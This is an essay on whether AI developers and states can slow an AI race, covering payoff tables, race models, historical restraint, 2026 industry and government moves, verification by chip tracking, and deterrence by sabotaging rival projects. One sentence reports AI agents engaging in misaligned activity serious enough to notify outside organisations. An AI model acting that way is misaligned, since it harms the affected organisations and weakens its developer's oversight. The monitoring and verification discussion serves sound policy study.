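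Developers could make the work easier for people to check by requiring agents to supply proofs where possible, explain each change separately, and prefer designs that people understand. If a developer rejects a design that would make its model 5% better but that nobody can explain, it will have a slightly weaker model but understand much better what it has built. Whether it can keep rejecting such designs depends on what its competitors do.

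## Whether competing companies and states can slow down

A developer that rejects a more capable design because nobody understands it, or that adds a month to its safety reviews, gives its rivals a chance to get ahead. Employees of the leading developers wrote in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from July 2026, that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Whether they could slow down together depends on what each would gain by racing and what each expects the others to do.

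### Two kinds of race

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose either to race, by doing AI research as fast as they can, or to pace their research. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a simple model, two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down. If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, so both race and get 1 when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies it to the AI companies. Trust doesn't help, because each rival does better by racing even if it is certain the other will slow down.

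Now suppose that an AI system built in haste is quite likely to harm its own developer, so racing alone pays only 2.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A should now do whatever B does. If B paces with probability *q*, A gets 3*q* on average by pacing and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, by racing. Pacing is better whenever *q* is above 50%. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side needs only assurance that the other will pace.

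In an assurance game, the belief that a race is inevitable can be self-fulfilling. Suppose each developer thinks the other is 60% likely to pace. Pacing is then worth 1.8 and racing 1.6, so both pace. If essays convince them that nobody can slow AI down, and each lowers its estimate to 40%, pacing is worth 1.2 and racing 1.4. Both then race, and the forecast in the essays comes true only because the developers believed it. The "silent consensus" that Ball describes could do harm in this way even if it has no other basis.

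The game developers are in depends on how dangerous they think winning would be. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) gives each of two players ten units of wealth and charges one unit for building powerful AI. A player who builds alone takes the other's ten units, unless the AI destroys everything. With these payoffs, each player should copy the other if the chance of destruction is between 45% and 90%. Below that range, each should build whatever the other does, and above it, neither should build. Grace made the payoffs up, so the percentages mean little by themselves. But the example shows that two developers who disagree about the danger may be playing different games, and the one who sees less danger may race however much the other trusts it.

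Other people can change the payoffs. If a government imposed a two-point fine for racing, racing alone in the first table would score 2 and racing together would score −1, so both developers would pace even if they didn't trust each other. Repeating the game also helps. Suppose each developer will pace as long as the other always has. Racing then gains one point now but loses two in every later round, so it isn't worthwhile if each round has at least a one-in-three chance of being followed by another. Near an intelligence explosion, though, a developer might expect to gain such a large lead that there would be no later round.

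### How rivalry erodes safety

Developers can also choose how many precautions to give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams, each with a capability between 0 and *μ*. Each team picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team's enmity *e* ranges from 0, if it doesn't mind a rival's success, to 1, if it considers that success as bad as a disaster.

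If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, each of the *n* teams settles on

*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or on full safety if this comes to more than 1. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of a disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If there are two teams and enmity falls to 0.5, both choose full safety and the risk disappears.

Knowing more about rivals often makes the race more dangerous. With two bitter rivals and *μ* equal to 1, the risk rises from 50% to about 67% when both teams know each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is barely ahead stays ahead by cutting its safety level to its lead divided by its enmity. If it leads by 0.2 and enmity is 1, it accepts an 80% chance of disaster. Adding teams also usually raises the risk, but Armstrong and colleagues found that it can lower the risk when each team knows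 only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

This is a reason to be cautious about plans for developers to publish how capable their AI systems are, as OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to do. But the teams in the model cannot make agreements, and real developers would need information to enforce an agreement. An outside evaluator could confirm that a company had kept to a limit without telling its rivals how close behind they were.

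Racing can be the wrong choice even when a rival is reckless. In one of Grace's examples, the rival puts all its effort into capability, and a team that switches entirely to safety gives up its 50% chance of being first. But half the value of the team's safety work also reaches the rival, and that is worth more than the lost chance of winning. This result depends on the numbers chosen, and the team would have much less reason to do the safety work if the rival would ignore it.

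### Technologies that people held back

People have often declined to use valuable technologies. Grace notes that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. Hardly anyone has tried to clone humans or genetically engineer children, even though no treaty binds all the countries that could. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies there.

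The research group AI Impacts has studied three cases of restraint in detail: geoengineering, nuclear power and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) estimates that cooling the planet artificially would bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year, at a thousandth of the cost. Opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most of the research. Korzekwa attributes much of the restraint in all three cases to social norms backed by regulation. Regulators get blamed for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful.

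These cases are weaker evidence than they appear from the sums involved, because most of the benefit would have gone to the public. A drug company that finished its vaccine a month earlier might not have earned much more. An AI developer, by contrast, can charge for its product. Barnett and colleagues also reply, fairly, that human cloning would not give anyone an advantage for decades.

Restraint has failed when a state expected a military advantage. In 1949, a committee of leading American scientists, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, advised against developing the hydrogen bomb. President Truman went ahead in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test, and both countries soon had the weapon. A 1972 treaty banned biological weapons but had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands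 of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the programme only in 1992.

Violations of the 1987 agreement on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer, were much easier to detect. In 2018, scientists noticed from air samples that somebody was making one of them again. They traced much of it to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists CFCs as a possible further case.

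| Technology | Gain from going ahead | Visibility of a violation | Who had to hold back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Small, and decades away | Low in the laboratory, higher after a birth | Many laboratories | Almost nobody tried |
| CFCs | Modest, because substitutes existed | High, through air samples | Manufacturers in many countries | Nearly all stopped |
| Nuclear power | Large, but spread across society | Very high | Each country by itself | Some countries gave it up |
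| Biological weapons | Uncertain military value | Low | Every state | At least one large violation |
| Hydrogen bomb | Large military value within years | High for tests, low for research | At first, two states | Both built it |
| Frontier AI | Large profits and military value, perhaps within months | High for data centres, low for what they compute | A few developers, mostly in two countries | Undecided |

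The main reason for pessimism is that the expected gains from winning a race to build AI are most like those from the hydrogen bomb. It is more encouraging that AI has few developers and that large data centres are easier to find than a biological laboratory. But two differences from nuclear power make AI harder to hold back. First, opposition to new reactors meant that engineers learned less, which slowed progress in building them, whereas an AI developer can learn a great deal from a model it never releases. Second, Korzekwa points out that the risks of nuclear power grow with the number of plants, while a single AI system might endanger everyone. Norms that stopped half the world's superintelligence projects might therefore achieve very little, even though the same reduction in reactors would be a success.

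### What the developers did in 2026

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter appeared on 28 July. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies building frontier models. By that evening, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

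A letter signed by AI workers asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research, but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet. In Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, a policy researcher who had spoken to many of the signers says that they want only the option of a pause. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the wording was too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, they would close it at once. The mild wording probably attracted more signatures, but it also meant that signing required little commitment.

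The heads of the companies went further in September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. If the developers are in an assurance game, such statements are valuable because they make each company more confident that the others will hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma they have very little value, since a company that planned to race would also want its rivals to believe it was slowing down. Actions that require a company to give something up are therefore better evidence that it will hold back.

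AI companies have delayed some of their models. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks. But OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, that same month, so its customers waited only a few weeks longer. A developer can also keep using an unreleased model for its own research, in which case shelving the release does not slow self-improvement.

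In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, a decision that the organisers of a November statement against the company cited, according to The Next Web. A company in a prisoner's dilemma has good reason to drop such commitments. In an assurance game, dropping them gives other developers more reason to race, because they are less sure that Anthropic will hold back.

AI companies face strong financial pressure not to slow down. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI. Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in September while telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Staying private may make it easier for the company to accept delays.

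Competition law is another obstacle. It generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and an agreement to build better models more slowly could look like that. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination would need government support for this reason. The New York State Assembly (2026) published an appeal from the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws, who want developers to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. The companies would probably want legal protection before joining one.

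### What governments have done

Even when AI companies are competing, a government can quickly slow a leading one down by stopping it from selling a product. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in the summer of 2026 to comply with American export controls. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The government had published few rules, so the companies could not easily predict what it would do next.

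Restrictions on research have been much weaker. The companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September. Reuters reported in December that six of them had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Neither measure requires anyone to slow down, though the auditors would be useful if a later agreement did. VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* at the start of December that there were still no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

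David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's proposed law "regulatory capture", meaning that the biggest companies would use regulation to protect themselves. He argues that a large developer with one family of models can afford audits and evaluators, while a small company with many custom models cannot. This is a reasonable objection to applying the same rules to everyone, but it is much weaker against rules that cover only the few companies able to train frontier models. In September, Sacks also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. They can do that to some extent, as their delays show, but a company that fears being overtaken has good reason to want its rivals bound by law as well.

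Attempts to ban superintelligence have not succeeded so far. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported in 2025 that more than 50,000 people had signed an open letter calling for a ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but Congress has not passed it. According to Reason, Casar now wants the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement.

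On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". Hassabis endorsed the idea the same day. Governments should easily agree on the principle, because hardly any of them want to lose control. They will find it harder to agree on what they would give up and who would check that they had done so.

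### Competition with China

The most common objection to slowing down in the United States is that China would not slow down too. Leavy (2026) raises it in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei partly agrees, writing that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese projects allows. If American developers were four months ahead and stopped for six months, a Chinese developer that kept going would overtake them.

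A developer that is ahead would lose ground by stopping, but it can slow to its rival's speed without losing any of its lead. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Because research does not speed up in proportion to computing power, the American developer might be about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. By the same estimate, it could cut the computing power it uses for research by about 70% and still keep up.

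Parrack adds that rushing has its own drawbacks. Forced pauses, failed training runs and the cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and it has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. A steadier pace might avoid some of this. It would also give developers time to improve their security, and a lead is worth little if somebody can steal the model overnight. These arguments support a moderate slowdown, but not one lasting many years, during which China could make or buy more chips.

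Many American advocates of safety therefore also want to restrict chip sales. Testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China catches up. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead and should not squander their advantage in computing power. Export controls give American developers more room to slow down, but they may also raise what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the belief, common in Washington, that whoever builds human-level AI first wins everything. Chinese officials who hear this have more reason to race and to doubt that an American offer to slow down is sincere.

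Chinese statements leave some room for an agreement. In 2023, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing, including Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in January 2025 against disorderly competition in AI, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation that July. But neither official offered to slow frontier research, and in 2025 the Chinese government set a target for more than 90% of key sectors to use AI agents and devices by 2030.

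In September 2026, Berkowitz saw no sign that anyone in China was having the same change of heart as the American executives. But that month the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, though it doesn't limit anyone's research.

Many safety rules would not need Chinese agreement. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that outside audits and chip location checks might slow American progress by about another 1%. The post also notes that even Pause AI, an unusually strict campaign group, mainly wants an international pause that China would have to join.

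### What inspectors would have to see

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a state can secretly break an agreement when nobody checks compliance. An agreement to slow AI would be easiest to check by tracking chips. Inspectors could record each advanced chip as it left the factory, visit the data centres that used them, and compare the electricity each centre used with the work its owners had declared. Because only a few companies make these chips, governments could begin with those companies' sales records.

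Inspectors could check what the chips were computing by requiring a developer to save copies of its model and training data at regular intervals. They could then repeat a small part of the training to see whether they got the same result. They might also examine chips at random for undeclared work. If 1% of a company's chips were doing forbidden research and inspectors examined 50 chips a month, they would have about a 39% chance of catching the violation in the first month and a 95% chance within six months. That would be good enough for most treaties, but it could be too slow if one generation of AI took a month to build the next.

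Within one country, inspectors could also talk to people and read documents. Amodei compares the evaluators he wants inside companies to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The American and Chinese governments would be very unlikely to give each other's inspectors that access. Verification between rivals would have to depend more on equipment that reports what kind of work the chips are doing without revealing the model.

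### Draft treaties and limits on chips

Researchers at MIRI published a draft treaty in November 2025 for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. It would also ban research that makes dangerous AI easier to build.

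An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at full speed. At an average of 40% of that speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the limit, so a few hidden chips would not matter much. But a thousand hidden chips would need only about 29 days. Inspectors would therefore have to find even quite small data centres, which would be difficult if they missed 1.5% of existing chips, as *AI 2040* assumes.

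The ban on research is needed because better algorithms would gradually undo the training limit, or any other limit on computing power. But some research on algorithms needs few chips, so the ban would be much harder to check than the training limit. That limit also wouldn't stop existing agents from doing AI research, which many of them could not yet do well when MIRI wrote the draft treaty.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes limits on the computing power used to train and run AI systems. He wants governments to keep accounts of all large-scale AI computation and enforce hard limits through the law and security features in the chips, similar to those in phones. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would be liable for any harm, even if they had taken reasonable care. This would reduce the profit from racing,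 much like the fine in the first table. Safer, more limited systems would face lighter rules, so companies could still make money from AI.

Limits on running AI systems would cover agents that already exist, and building limits into chips would require less trust between governments. But millions of chips without built-in limits are already in use. Governments would have to collect or monitor those chips, or wait years for them to wear out. Engineers would also have to make the limits in new chips very hard to remove, because a state has far more resources to tamper with a chip than a thief has to unlock a phone.

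### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states could restrain one another without an agreement. If one state seemed close to using AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage its AI project. They might corrupt a training run through a cyberattack, damage a power supply or, as a last resort, bomb a data centre. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and argues that the leading states are already in roughly this position.

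*What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, gives a reason to take such threats seriously. A country that builds powerful AI first wins only if it can also stop the others from building it. The others know this, so each has a strong motive to strike before a rival succeeds. Aguirre sees this as one way the race could lead to war, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope the threat would keep states from racing.

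Suppose successful sabotage reduces the payoff of racing alone in the tables from 4 to 0. If sabotage succeeds half the time, the average payoff of racing alone is 2, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into the assurance game. Each state would then hold back if it thought the other was likely to.

Deterrence requires each state to know what the others are doing. Rapid self-improvement could look from outside like an ordinary busy data centre, whereas a nuclear test is hard to miss. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate how much the company had sped up, and foreign spies would see much less. They might discover the dangerous stage too late if it lasted only a few weeks. Sabotage might also achieve little, because a developer can keep copies of its model elsewhere and its researchers would remember how they built it.

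A mistaken attack could be disastrous. If there were a 5% chance each year that one nuclear power mistook another's ordinary research for a bid to dominate it and attacked, the chance of at least one such attack within ten years would be about 40%. States that feared sabotage would also have a reason to hide or bury their data centres, which would make mistakes more likely. Inspections could reduce this danger by letting each side confirm that the other was not about to win, but governments would have to agree to them first.
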